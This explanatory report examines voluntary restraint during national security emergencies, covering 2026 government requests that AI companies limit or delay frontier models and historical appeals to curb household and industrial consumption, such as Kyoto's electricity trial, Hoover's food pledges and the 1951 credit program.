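# Voluntary Restraint on Frontier AI in a National Security Emergency

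## What voluntary restraint means in an emergency

Voluntary restraint is holding back from something one is legally free to do, whether or not anyone applies pressure. Governments have asked for it in wars and droughts, often before imposing legal limits, and in 2026 the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems received similar requests. In June the US government asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to limit the launch of its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. OpenAI agreed, but its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default". In September Dario Amodei, the head of the competing AI company Anthropic, called for deliberately slowing the rate at which the best models improve. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day, as Martin recounted in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals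 Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

Neither request obliged a company to comply. The question is whether such requests can keep a company from training or selling a model, for how long, and what happens to the restraint once the alarm has passed.

### From appeal to order

Requests to hold back differ in what a refusal costs. Most cases fit on a ladder of four rungs:

1. A bare appeal. Someone asks, and refusing carries no penalty. When the request is an open one, addressed to the public, to firms or to a profession, it is a public appeal. Amodei's call belongs here, since Anthropic has no means of punishing a rival that ignores it.
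2. A request with a threat behind it. The company expects that refusing will bring an order, a law or another penalty. That expectation is the threat of compulsion, and nobody has to voice it.
3. A negotiated agreement. The two sides settle terms, and usually each gives something up. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is a recent case. It favoured placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, as Amodei noted in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).
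4. An order. A law or binding directive takes away the freedom to refuse, and the restraint stops being voluntary. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*.

The ladder ranks arrangements by how tightly they bind a company. More binding arrangements do not necessarily involve more pressure, since a company may sign an agreement willingly but grant a request because it fears what comes next.

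Much of what officials and companies describe as voluntary is a request backed by a threat. This is partly because the government making the request may also be the company's regulator, customer or opponent in court, so it hardly needs to mention what it could do. The word "voluntary" also suits both parties. Officials don't need a statute to make a request and are less likely to be sued over it, and the company can still deny that agreeing set a precedent.

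Official discretion adds to the pressure on AI companies. Under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, they may submit their most powerful models for up to 30 days of government testing before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that the order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. But the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, has wide latitude in deciding which models qualify. In CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*, Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the voluntary design but warned that this latitude could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it is clashing with.

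Compliance alone does not show which rung a case belongs on, because a penalty would appear only after a refusal. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 in the same month as the order against Anthropic and called them "the strongest path to broader availability", which suggests it believed refusing would have meant a longer wait. But a source told the news site Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026) that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. The threat of a penalty was probably part of why OpenAI complied, but it is hard to say how large a part.

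### Who holds back, and from what

When a government asks households to turn down the heating, it asks millions of people to give up a little each. One refusal hardly matters, and nobody can check more than a few homes. A request to producers may go to only a handful of firms, and an official can call the heads of all of them in an afternoon. Each firm gives up a good deal, answers to its shareholders, and may lose customers to any competitor that declines, so one refusal can undo the whole effort.

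AI developers are producers, so evidence from households applies only indirectly to appeals made to them. It can show fading, the weakening of an appeal's effect over time or as officials repeat it. It is much less useful for understanding how a firm behaves when a rival is close behind.

AI developers hold back frontier models, which are the most capable models in existence at the time, so the models that qualify change as newer ones arrive. US policy uses a narrower term, "covered frontier model", based on a model's ability to carry out cyber operations. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), federal agencies are to set the threshold through a classified testing process, and the NSA then decides which models cross it.

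Developers make such a model in stages. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns general patterns from a very large amount of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks, a scoring process grades the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many developers then choose a staged release, giving the finished model to a few selected users first and to everyone later if nothing goes wrong.

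Developers can exercise restraint in developing a model or in releasing it. Development restraint means delaying, shrinking or stopping the training of a more capable model. In November 2026, for example, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model at least six weeks late, in January instead of November. He attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety and not to any incident, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Release restraint means withholding a finished model, or a finding made with it, from some or all users. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 is an example.

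Restraint on deployment leaves risks that restraint on development avoids, because a company that withholds a finished model still has it. Its staff can use the model, perhaps to build its successor, thieves can steal it, and managers can reverse the decision in a day. If the training run has not begun, there is no model to steal. But restraint on development is harder to verify. Customers know whether they have access to a product, while outsiders can hardly tell what a data centre is training, so they must take a promise to restrain development largely on trust.

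### Declared emergencies and asserted ones

"Emergency" has a precise meaning in US law and a looser one in politics. The Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers (Goitein 2025, *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*). Congress has granted such powers by statute, and the National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs how a president activates them. The president must specifically declare a national emergency, send the proclamation to Congress immediately and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal (text on govinfo). He must also specify which statutory powers he intends to use. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* lists this requirement among the act's main changes. The legal opinion *Emergency Statutes That Do Not Expressly Require a National Emergency Declaration* explains that several statutes fall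 outside these rules and that the president must report to Congress what the government spends under a declaration.

The Brennan Center, a policy institute that tracks emergency statutes, has identified 137 powers that may become available when the president declares a national emergency, and 13 more that follow a declaration by Congress. The National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency. A declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but the Brennan Center describes renewals as routine. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the vote, as Trump did when Congress tried to end the emergency he had declared to pay for a wall on the southern border.

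As of early December 2026, no president appears to have declared a national emergency over AI. The closest anyone has come is Senator Bernie Sanders, who told the Senate on 2 December that AI was a national emergency but has no power to declare one. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the speech changed no law and that no vote followed. Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) had not moved since it went to committee in September.

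On 26 August 2026, Trump declared a national emergency over the bulk-power system, the large-scale part of the electricity grid (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency*, 2026). In his June order on AI, by contrast, he wrote only of "new national security considerations" (reprinted in Magnolia Tribune, *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models*, 2026).

Officials have therefore asserted, but not declared, the emergency behind the AI requests of 2026. Companies feel pressure in both cases, so a useful definition of a national security emergency covers any situation that a government treats as an urgent threat to the nation, whether or not it has formally declared an emergency. The legal difference still matters because a declaration has a date, a list of powers and an expiry that someone must act to postpone, while an asserted emergency has none of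 these. It can be hard to establish afterwards when, or whether, an asserted emergency ended.

A government can compel companies without declaring an emergency. The Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic when apparently no AI emergency was in force. Even Sanders's speech may influence companies. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and he plans to bring his bill back in January, so a company deciding today whether to grant a request has more reason to expect a law than it had in the summer.

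The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* argues that dread of catastrophe could lead state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers over AI before any emergency has occurred. In many states, a governor who declares an emergency can suspend regulations and commandeer private property under statutes that legislators wrote with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind. The paper proposes that a declaration require objective, verifiable findings, and that a laboratory's internal warning not be enough unless someone independent has examined it. This is a sensible guard against abuse, but the first evidence of a dangerous model will often be inside the company that built it, and outside confirmation takes time. Until that confirmation arrives, officials who accept such a rule can do little under emergency law except ask the company for restraint.

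### The free-rider problem

Every leading AI company could believe that the world would be safer if they all slowed down, and each might still continue at full speed. When one company slows down, there is more time to develop better safeguards. That benefits everyone, including free riders, who benefit from others' restraint without holding back themselves. But only the company that slows down loses customers and falls behind. Martin compares this situation to a prisoner's dilemma, the standard puzzle in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. In his account, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage.

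A company may behave this way because it hopes to exploit the restraint of others, or only because it fears that others will exploit its own. Good assurance removes the fear but not the hope. It might even strengthen the hope, since a company that knows its rivals have stopped also knows how much it stands to gain by continuing.

Free riding can do more damage among AI developers than among households. A family that waters its lawn in a drought uses only a little of the water its neighbours have saved, but a developer that releases a model as dangerous as the one its rival withheld may cause the harm that the rival gave up revenue to prevent.

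Amodei argues that competition can also encourage restraint through a "Race to the Top", in which job candidates and, sometimes, customers favour a company for its responsible practices and competitors copy those practices to keep up. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the argument is more plausible for practices such as outside testing than for pausing while others advance. Yet Anthropic did postpone its own pretraining, and Amodei presents the company's steps as unilateral. That delay is evidence against the view that the free-rider problem rules out restraint.

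### How much, how long, and what followed

Cases as different as an appeal to save water in a drought and the delayed release of an AI model can be compared by how much people or firms held back, for how long, and what followed.

The amount of restraint is measured against what the company would otherwise have done, which is usually hard to know. GPT-5.6 went at first to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already thought it might need to stagger the launch, but had not expected such severe limits. The request therefore accounts for only part of the restriction. Slowing development is also a different amount of restraint from stopping it. Amodei wants a slower pace but calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so a company could agree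 with him without agreeing to a pause.

How much the length of a delay matters depends on how fast the field moves. According to the website Automated Home, GPT-5.6 launched broadly on 9 July, just under two weeks after the preview began. Two weeks is trivial in a war, but it matters more in an industry where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei said in defending his six-week delay.

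The measure "what followed" covers how the restraint ended (the asker withdrew the request, an order replaced it, or the company gave up), whether a rival filled the gap, and persistence, meaning how much of the restraint remained after the emergency or the appeal ended. If no harm follows, that is weak evidence that the restraint worked, because the harm might never have come anyway. This measure can't be filled in yet for Anthropic's delay. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

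## Appeals to the public to use less food, fuel, water and power

Households offer the best-measured evidence on how long an appeal keeps working, because utilities meter household use. But officials have rarely relied on an appeal alone. Usually prices rose, dealers faced new rules or the weather changed at the same time, so a fall in consumption after an appeal does not show that the appeal caused it. Two studies, one in Kyoto and one in San Diego, come closest to isolating the effect, but they reach different conclusions about whether it lasts.

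### How an appeal lowers consumption, and why it fades

An appeal first has to make people notice something they normally ignore. Few households know how much electricity they are using, and even a reminder that doesn't ask them to save leads them to use less. Gilbert and Graff Zivin, two economists who studied hourly smart-meter readings, found that households cut their electricity use by 0.6% to 1% after a bill arrived. Attention then lapses until the next bill, so electricity use rises and falls with the billing cycle.

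People who notice an appeal still need a reason to comply, because saving is a nuisance and one household's saving makes no perceptible difference to the total. People do comply, even though standard economic theory predicts that a request without a change in price will have no effect. The usual explanation is that they feel a duty to help and get some satisfaction from doing so, which economists call a "warm glow".

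People feel that duty more easily when others seem to be doing their share. Someone who turns off the air conditioning and then hears the neighbours' still running may decide that the sacrifice is pointless and unfair. Campaigns therefore try to make compliance visible and to show people what they have achieved, for example with a display in the kitchen or a reservoir level on the evening news. The effects are real but small. *Moral Suasion and Economic Incentives* (Ito, Ida and Tanaka, 2018) cites earlier experiments in which reports comparing a household with its neighbours cut electricity use by about 1%, and postcards telling customers that someone was observing their use cut it by 2.7%.

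The response to an appeal can fade at any of these points. People notice a message less as it becomes familiar, an effect psychologists call habituation. Someone who has sat through three hot afternoons without air conditioning may feel they have done their part. If the lights stay on, people may conclude that officials exaggerated, even if their own saving prevented a blackout. A higher price depends on none of this, because the household pays it every hour whether or not anyone feels a duty to save.

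Savings can also run out while people are still trying, because a family that has already stopped watering its lawn cannot cut that use again. Water planners call this demand hardening, and in the figures it is easily mistaken for fading effort.

### The Kyoto experiment

Ito and colleagues tested directly whether the effect of appeals fades, in the summer of 2012 and the following winter. They wrote to all 40,710 residential electricity customers in one area of Kyoto prefecture, offering a smart meter, an in-home display and 24,000 yen (about $240) for taking part. After exclusions, such as homes without internet access, they randomly assigned 691 households to three groups: 154 received appeals, 384 faced higher prices, and a control group of 153 got only the meter, the display and the payment.

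When the forecast for the next day was above 31°C in summer or below 14°C in winter, the appeal group received a text message at 4 pm asking them to use less electricity during a set three-hour peak. The price group received a similar message with the price they would pay during the peak, which was 65, 85 or 105 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of the usual 25 or so. The groups received these messages on 15 days in the summer and 21 in the winter.

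They estimated the effects with the equation

ln xᵢₜ = βMᵢₜ + γEᵢₜ + θᵢ + λₜ + ηᵢₜ

where xᵢₜ is the electricity that household i used in half-hour t. M equals 1 when a household is under an appeal, and E equals 1 when it is under a higher price. The term θᵢ accounts for how much a household normally uses, λₜ for anything that affects every household at once, such as the weather, and ηᵢₜ is the error. β and γ therefore measure how far each group departed from the control group at the same moment. Because the left-hand side is a logarithm, a β of −0.083 means a fall of about 8%.

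Averaged over a whole season, the appeals cut peak use by about 3% and the higher prices cut it by 15% to 16%. But the effect of the appeals disappeared quickly. The table gives the reduction in peak use for each successive set of three event days, converted from Ito and colleagues' estimates and rounded.

| Event days | Appeal, summer | Appeal, winter | Price, summer | Price, winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
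| 1–3 | 8% | 8% | 17% | 17% |
| 4–6 | 3% | 2% | 18% | 19% |
| 7–9 | 0% | 0% | 16% | 15% |
| 10–12 | 1% | 3% | 14% | 15% |
| 13–15 | 0% | 1% | 12% | 15% |
| 16–18 | – | 2% | – | 16% |
| 19–21 | – | 1% | – | 15% |

After the first three event days, the appeal group was statistically indistinguishable from the control group. The researchers then paused the experiment for about three months. When they resumed in winter, the response to the appeal returned to its original 8%, then faded as quickly as before. The event days were not always consecutive, so the fading seems to have depended more on the number of requests than on the number of weeks.

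For three months after each season's messages stopped, the price group still used about 8% less at peak times than the control group, but the appeal group's savings did not last. In a follow-up survey, the two groups were about equally likely to have bought an efficient air conditioner, so new appliances probably don't explain the difference. The price group was more likely to report changed habits. Survey answers are weak evidence, but meter readings also showed the price group using less outside peak hours, as one would expect if habits had changed.

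The study's design is strong, but only 154 households received appeals, so the estimates for the later event days have a standard error of about three percentage points. The appeals could still have been saving a few per cent at the end without the study detecting it. The households were also volunteers and perhaps keener than average to save energy, though that should have made the appeals look more effective.

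The experiment also tested only routine requests. Each message was worded like the last, and no blackout or worsening crisis gave people a new reason to comply. People may respond differently to an appeal in an emergency that everyone can see.

### San Diego in 2000–01

San Diego households faced conditions much closer to an emergency. California had recently restructured its electricity market, and in 2000 the city's residents were the first in the state to pay retail rates that followed wholesale prices. Their rates doubled that summer. The state then capped them, but the crisis continued, and parts of California had rolling blackouts in early 2001. With rates capped, officials turned to appeals and advice to get people to use less power.

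In *What changes energy consumption?*, Reiss and White (2008) followed households through both phases. They used meter readings for 70,000 households, according to a summary from the journal's publisher, *Households significantly reduce electricity use when prices rise* (2008). When prices doubled, the average household cut its use by about 13% within 60 days, and more than a third of households cut theirs by over 20%. When prices fell again, consumption almost returned to its old level in about a month. The public campaigns that followed reduced average use by about 7%, and Reiss and White conclude that appeals and information programmes can produce "sustained reductions".

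In both Kyoto and San Diego, appeals reduced use by roughly half as much as a large price rise did, but the two cities differed in how long the effects lasted. In Kyoto, the effect of appeals vanished within days, while higher prices kept reducing use even after they ended. In San Diego, the effect of higher prices vanished within about a month, but the appeals kept working.

Part of the explanation is that the San Diego campaign relied on more than public spirit. It told people how to lower their electricity bills, which gave them a selfish reason to listen, and some of the changes it recommended, such as replacing a light bulb, keep saving electricity after the household has forgotten the campaign. Blackouts also reinforced its message, and in the summer of 2001 California offered rebates to households that cut their use enough.

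Another problem with the San Diego evidence is that everyone in the city lived through both the price rise and the campaign, so no group heard the appeals without first being shocked by their bills. Ito and colleagues point out that part of the 7% could be a lingering effect of the price spike. Bushnell and Mansur (2005) studied the same spike in *Consumption under Noisy Price Signals* and found that customers seemed to react more to their past bills than to current prices, which makes a lingering effect more plausible. If so, a frightening bill from August could have made people more careful in the winter. But consumption had already rebounded in between, which lingering caution alone does not explain.

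The Kyoto trial better shows what an appeal does by itself, because the researchers assigned the appeal at random. The San Diego case suggests that an appeal's effect can last for months when it comes with useful advice and an obvious crisis, although nobody knows how much of the 7% was due to the appeal.

### Hoover and the food pledges, 1917–18

Herbert Hoover, the future president, ran the best-known American campaign of this kind. He made his first appeal on 19 June 1917, two months after the country entered the First World War, at a meeting of women's organisations in Washington. According to the National Archives' *In Freedom's Name*, President Wilson set up the US Food Administration under Hoover on 10 August. Its task was to free up food for the army and the European Allies.

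Hoover asked households to observe meatless, wheatless, porkless and sweetless days rather than cut their consumption by a set percentage. According to Teaching American History's *Food Will Win the War*, women signed a pledge to follow the Food Administration's directions and received two cards, one for the kitchen and one for the window. Neighbours could see from the window cards who had signed and infer who had not.

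The appeal to households was backed by rules for everyone who sold to them. Hoover could set wheat prices and buy and distribute wheat, and his state administrators oversaw licences for restaurants and other businesses. A dealer who refused to comply could lose the licence, and with it the business. In Oregon, the government set the size of bakers' loaves and county officials monitored compliance. The system relied on goodwill, but strict rules "kept people honest", according to the Oregon Secretary of State's *Conservation Becomes Second Nature*. From January 1918, even shoppers who ignored the pledge could generally buy wheat flour only if they bought an equal weight of other cereals with it.

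The campaign also warned openly that saving might become compulsory. One wartime text, reproduced in *American Women and the War Experience*, told women to "make economy fashionable lest it become obligatory".

According to the National Archives, American exports of meat, sugar and breadstuffs (grain and flour) had tripled from their pre-war level by 1918 through "coercion plus volunteerism". This may overstate the campaign's effect. Food exports had already risen steeply in 1915, when the Allies began buying on a huge scale, long before anyone signed a pledge. Food prices also rose sharply during the war, which would have made families economise even without the campaign. Exports depend on the harvest as well, so they are an indirect measure of what households ate.

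Hoover's campaign lasted about a year and a half, and the government lifted the restrictions soon after the armistice in November 1918. The campaign shows that a government can avoid consumer ration books for that long when it controls the food trade. It is nearly impossible to know how much the pledges contributed.

### Petrol on the East Coast, 1941–42

In 1941 the government made a much less well-supported appeal to save petrol. The East Coast received nearly all its oil by tanker, and that spring the United States lent Britain part of its tanker fleet. Harold Ickes, the interior secretary and coordinator of oil supplies, asked eastern motorists to use a third less petrol. From early August, filling stations on the coast closed overnight at his request.

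Drivers cut their petrol use by far less than a third. Petrol prices had risen only slightly, so drivers had no financial reason to save. Within weeks the government cut deliveries to filling stations by 10%, which ended the voluntary phase after only part of one summer.

They also had reasons to doubt Ickes. The country was still at peace and the pumps were full. The railways claimed to have thousands of idle tank cars that could carry oil east, and in September a Senate committee concluded there was no real shortage. When Britain returned some of the tankers that autumn, the government lifted the restrictions, which must have confirmed the suspicions of anyone who had ignored them.

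The shortage became undeniable in early 1942, when German submarines sank tankers along the coast, some within sight of the beaches. The government introduced fuel coupons in 17 eastern states that May and extended them to the whole country in December, largely to save rubber for tyres. The appeal was made in a peacetime summer and the coupons were introduced during a war, so comparing their results is not a fair test of the two methods. Nobody found out what an appeal alone could have achieved after the sinkings began.

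### Water in California, 2015 and 2021

In January 2014, during a severe drought, Governor Jerry Brown asked Californians to cut their water use voluntarily by 20%. They achieved at most about half of that. On 1 April 2015 he ordered towns and cities to use 25% less than in 2013. He announced the order in the Sierra Nevada, standing on bare ground that would normally have been under several feet of snow.

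The order applied to about 400 urban water suppliers, not directly to households. The State Water Board gave each supplier its own target, with a cut of up to 36% for those whose customers used the most, and could fine suppliers that fell short. The suppliers then limited watering days, paid people to remove their lawns, and in some places added drought surcharges. From June 2015 to May 2016 the state saved 24.5%, almost exactly the statewide target. After that, the board let suppliers set their own targets based on how much water they had.

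In July 2021, during another drought, Governor Gavin Newsom asked Californians to voluntarily cut their water use by 15% from 2020 levels. Savings in the first month were under 2%. In March 2022, after an unusually dry start to the year, urban use was about 19% higher than in March 2020. When Newsom withdrew the request in March 2023, after a very wet winter, the cumulative saving was about 7%.

The 2015 order achieved 98% of its target and the 2021 appeal less than half, but the comparison is not entirely fair to the appeal. Many Californians had already taken out lawns and replaced fittings after 2015, so the 2021 appeal started from a lower level of use, and further savings were harder to make (known as demand hardening). Drought surcharges also helped in 2015, although they were partly a result of the order, since suppliers needed some way to reach their targets.

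Brown's own voluntary request is a better comparison for his order than Newsom's request, because it covered the same drought, largely the same lawns and the same baseline year. Savings more than doubled once the order replaced it. The worsening drought probably accounts for some of the increase, but the order also gave each supplier a target to meet and a regulator to answer to, which publicity had not done.

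### The text alert of 6 September 2022

The shortest of these campaigns were California's Flex Alerts, each of which asks people to save electricity voluntarily for one evening, usually between 4 and 9 pm. The California Independent System Operator (California ISO), which runs most of the state's grid, issued one on ten days in a row during a heat wave from 31 August to 9 September 2022. California ISO's *Conservation helped reliability; another Flex Alert today* (2022), published on 1 September, credited consumers with helping to keep the grid stable the day before.

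By 6 September that was no longer enough. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration, demand reached a record 51,426 megawatts at 4:55 pm, even though a Flex Alert was in force and the operator had also called on its demand-response programmes. Customers in these programmes agree in advance to cut their use when asked, often for payment. At 5:17 pm the operator declared the last stage of emergency before rolling blackouts. At 5:45 pm the state sent an emergency alert to mobile phones, asking people to turn off or reduce non-essential power until 9 pm if their health allowed. Cal Advocates (2022), a state office that represents utility customers, gives this timeline.

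The Los Angeles Times' *A text asked millions of Californians to save energy* (2022) cites Elliot Mainzer, the grid operator's chief executive, as saying that demand fell by about 2,000 megawatts in the 20 to 30 minutes after the text. The operator later put the drop at 2,385 megawatts in 20 minutes, according to RTO Insider's *CAISO Reports on Summer Heat Wave Performance*. These estimates amount to 4% to 5% of the day's record demand. There were no rolling blackouts.

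Most households paid no more for electricity that evening than on any other, so a price rise cannot explain the drop. Payments might explain some of it, since San Diego Gas & Electric had nearly 600,000 residential customers in an incentive programme, according to the utility's *Conservation Efforts and Energy Storage Support Grid Reliability During Labor Day Heatwave*. The emergency declared at 5:17 pm may also have prompted other reductions in the same half-hour.

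The demand-response programmes also complicate the measurement. Cal Advocates place the record demand at the peak of a "snapback", the rebound that follows when a demand-response event ends and appliances come back on, so some fall after 4:55 pm was likely even without the text. Still, the text probably caused most of the drop, because a fall of this size within minutes of the message is hard to explain by the normal evening decline.

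It is less certain that the text prevented the blackouts. California also imported 8,000 megawatts from other states (Rives 2022), several times the 2,000 megawatts the text appears to have saved. But the grid was so close to its limit that it may have needed both to avoid blackouts.

The text alert also fits the Kyoto findings. In the psychology that Ito and colleagues draw on, a faded response can recover after a rest or when a new or stronger stimulus replaces the old one. The Flex Alert of 6 September was the seventh in a row, while the text was the first of its kind and arrived with the sound of an emergency warning. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *‘Back from the edge’*, the official who decided to send the text called it a game changer but was reluctant to use it too often for fear of weakening its effect. The state did not send another the next day.

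### Europe's gas target, 2022–23

In the same summer the European Union (EU) faced the loss of most of its Russian gas. In early August 2022 its governments agreed to try to use 15% less gas from August to the following March than their average for those months over the previous five years. The target was voluntary, but the regulation that set it let the member states, through the Council, declare a "Union alert" that would make it binding.

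The EU used about 18% less gas over eight months, beating its voluntary target. That looks like the best result any appeal has achieved. The Council never declared the alert, and governments extended the target for another year.

High prices could also explain the fall in gas use. In late August 2022 the European benchmark gas price briefly passed €300 per megawatt-hour, more than ten times its usual level before the crisis. Fertiliser plants and other heavy users of gas cut production or stopped because they could not afford to run, and they would have done so without any target. Household bills rose too. Germany's price cap covered only 80% of a household's usual consumption, so households still saved the full market price on each unit they did not use. The winter was also mild, which reduced heating demand.

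Power stations, however, needed more gas than they otherwise would have, because French nuclear plants were producing unusually little electricity and drought had reduced hydropower. Savings elsewhere had to make up for the extra gas use.

Much of the saving was compulsory for the people who did it. The EU set its target for governments, and several of them imposed rules to meet it. Spain limited air conditioning and heating in shops and public buildings, and Germany capped the temperature in most public offices at 19°C.

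The trigger may have encouraged governments to act early, but since nobody used it, its effect is hard to separate from the effect of prices. Prices and the weather probably caused most of the savings, given how large the price rise was. The target may have helped mainly by committing governments to a common number when each might otherwise have waited for the others to save.

### Short, specific and visibly urgent

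These cases suggest that appeals work best when they are short, specific and visibly urgent. The California text was a single request that applied until 9 pm on a day when Sacramento reached 116°F (47°C). Newsom's water request was open-ended and much easier to forget, and Ickes's petrol appeal had a clear target but no visible shortage.

The Kyoto appeals show that brevity and precision are not enough. Each asked households to use less electricity during three named hours of one day, but the response disappeared after about a week of such days. Those households had no sign that any particular day was worse than the last. This suggests that visible urgency is the most important of the three conditions, but its effect can't be separated from that of novelty. The California alert was both urgent and new, and the response to a second or third alert might have shown which mattered.

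Urgent appeals can also fail outright. Holladay, Price and Wanamaker, in *The Perverse Impact of Calling for Energy Conservation*, distinguish general appeals, which aim to change long-term behaviour, from calls to save power briefly while the grid is under strain. They found that the short-term calls brought no significant relief in the most critical hours and increased generation at other times, apparently because people shifted their consumption instead of reducing it. Someone who cools the house before a peak complies with the request but may use more electricity overall.

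The long campaigns that succeeded did not rely on appeals alone. Hoover's lasted well over a year, but he also controlled the food trade. Europe's first gas target lasted eight months, alongside extreme prices and national rules. In San Diego, where the reductions were apparently more than momentary, the appeals came with advice on cutting bills soon after a price shock. These cases are consistent with an appeal alone working only for days, though that limit was measured directly only in Kyoto.

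Prices also helped. Food and gas tend to get more expensive when they run short, so families who use less for their country's sake also save money. An AI developer that responds to an appeal by withholding a model loses sales instead.

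## Requests to industry to produce, lend or export less

A company that holds back alone may lose customers to its rivals. But if its rivals hold back too, buyers compete for a smaller supply and the price rises, so each company may earn more even though it sells less.

A large company can also change the total by itself. General Motors sold 46% of the new cars bought in the United States in 1980, according to Atsumi's *A review of Japanese voluntary export restraint (VER) on automobiles* (2017). If it alone had sold a fifth fewer cars, and its competitors had sold none to the customers it turned away, the market would have shrunk by 9%.

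A company this important can bargain, unlike a household asked to use less water. It may ask for scarce materials, protection from antitrust suits, or proof that its competitors have agreed to the same terms.

A request to industry can involve many firms. American officials dealt with 18 car makers in 1941, some 90,000 lenders in 1951 and about 500 corporations in 1965.

### Car output in 1941

In spring 1941 the United States was rearming but not yet at war, and its car factories were using steel, rubber and aluminium that the army wanted. William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, ran defence production at the Office of Production Management. In April he said the car industry had agreed to cut output by 20%, or about a million cars (*Motor-Car Output*, Wairarapa Times-Age, 1941). According to Time's *Autos*, every company had accepted the cut.

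The terms were easy to meet, since the cut applied to the 1942 model year, which began in August, and carmakers did not have to reduce output for four months. Sales were also booming. According to a contemporary account reproduced in *1941 automobile industry* (2013), the year's output of cars and trucks was 8% above that of 1940. If the industry had made a fifth less than this, it would still have made more vehicles than in 1938 or 1939.

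General Motors announced that it would not bring out new models for the 1943 season, and Time magazine expected other manufacturers to follow. This freed toolmakers and engineers for arms work, but it also saved the company the cost of a redesign. As long as every manufacturer kept its old models, none would lose buyers to a competitor's newer design.

The agreement on output lasted about four months, and the voluntary cut had barely begun when it ended. In July Leon Henderson, who headed a separate agency for prices and civilian supply, ordered a 50% cut, which Time described as the explosion of a long feud with Knudsen's office. On 21 August Henderson and Knudsen jointly ordered the industry to make 26% fewer cars over the next four months and half as many over the model year, according to *U.S. Curtails Output of Cars*.

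The car makers at that meeting had expected the order. Time reported that one of them wanted to know whether the quotas came with a guarantee of enough materials to fill them. When steel is short, a manufacturer may prefer guaranteed materials for half its usual output to permission to build as many cars as it can find steel for.

After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December, the government banned sales of new cars from 2 January 1942, as the Evening Post's *Turning Over to War* (1942) reported, and production after 2 February. It had first chosen 15 January for the production ban but postponed it after more than 400 dealers met a congressional committee, according to Seton Hall University's *Government Bans U.S. Auto Production* (1942).

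R. J. Thomas, the president of the car workers' union, blamed the delay on the industry's stalling. He was not neutral, since his union had proposed converting the factories a year earlier, but Defense Media Network's *Automobile Factories Switched to War Production as America Entered World War II* also describes executives as reluctant to give up plants in a boom year. The 1941 agreement was easy to check because cars are easy to count, but it was weak because the companies had agreed to so little.

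### The credit committees of 1951–52

The Korean War set off a rush of buying and borrowing in the United States, and prices rose quickly. In February 1951 President Truman asked four senior officials to study ways of restraining private credit. His memorandum listed voluntary action by private groups among the measures to consider, and raised the possibility of using emergency powers from the 1933 banking crisis to curtail bank lending (Truman Library, 1951).

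The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tried a voluntary approach first. It asked a group of financiers to draft principles for lenders, and the attorney general approved the resulting Voluntary Credit Restraint Program on 9 March. The Federal Reserve then wrote to about 90,000 lenders asking them to join, according to Powell (1951), the Federal Reserve governor who chaired the national committee. Lenders wanted to help but worried that meeting to discuss loans would break antitrust law. The Defense Production Act gave them some protection from that law.

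Under the principles, lenders were to judge a loan by its purpose. Credit for defence production or essential supplies was acceptable, but credit to speculate in goods or buy up existing companies was not. The national committee appointed 43 regional committees of lenders. A banker who was unsure about a loan could ask the nearest one for advice but still made the final decision.

These committees may have eased the worry that holding back only helps a competitor. A banker who refused a loan could tell the customer that the programme discouraged it, and could hope that other banks would say the same. But no committee could monitor 90,000 lenders, and a determined borrower could try many of them.

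Refusing a loan also cost the lender fairly little. It lost the interest on that loan, but credit was in demand and it could usually lend the money to somebody else. The programme asked lenders to change which loans they made at least as much as how many they made.

Lenders had reason to expect compulsion if they did not cooperate, because the government had already limited consumer and housing loans the previous autumn. Within a week of the programme's approval, Clark's *Draft Report on Mandatory Control of Credit* (1951), which lenders probably did not see, examined how the president could use emergency powers to halt the growth of bank credit.

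Borrowing grew more slowly after the spring of 1951, and inflation eased. How much the programme contributed is doubtful. Days before it began, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had agreed to stop holding down interest rates on government bonds, which made borrowing more expensive for everyone, and the panic buying was ending anyway. With the alarm over, the Federal Reserve suspended the programme in May 1952, after about 14 months, and no compulsory order replaced it.

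### Lending and investing abroad, 1965–74

By 1965 the United States had for years sent more dollars abroad than it received. Foreign governments could exchange those dollars for American gold, and officials feared for the currency. In February President Johnson asked banks and companies to send less money out of the country, though his requests to the two groups were quite different.

The Federal Reserve asked each bank to keep its foreign lending within 105% of its level at the end of 1964 and to report regularly. The Fed's chairman, William McChesney Martin, went through the request with bankers in person after they had met the president, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (1965). In March, Martin sent tentative guidelines to about 750 insurers, pension funds and other institutions, as the Federal Reserve (1965) announced.

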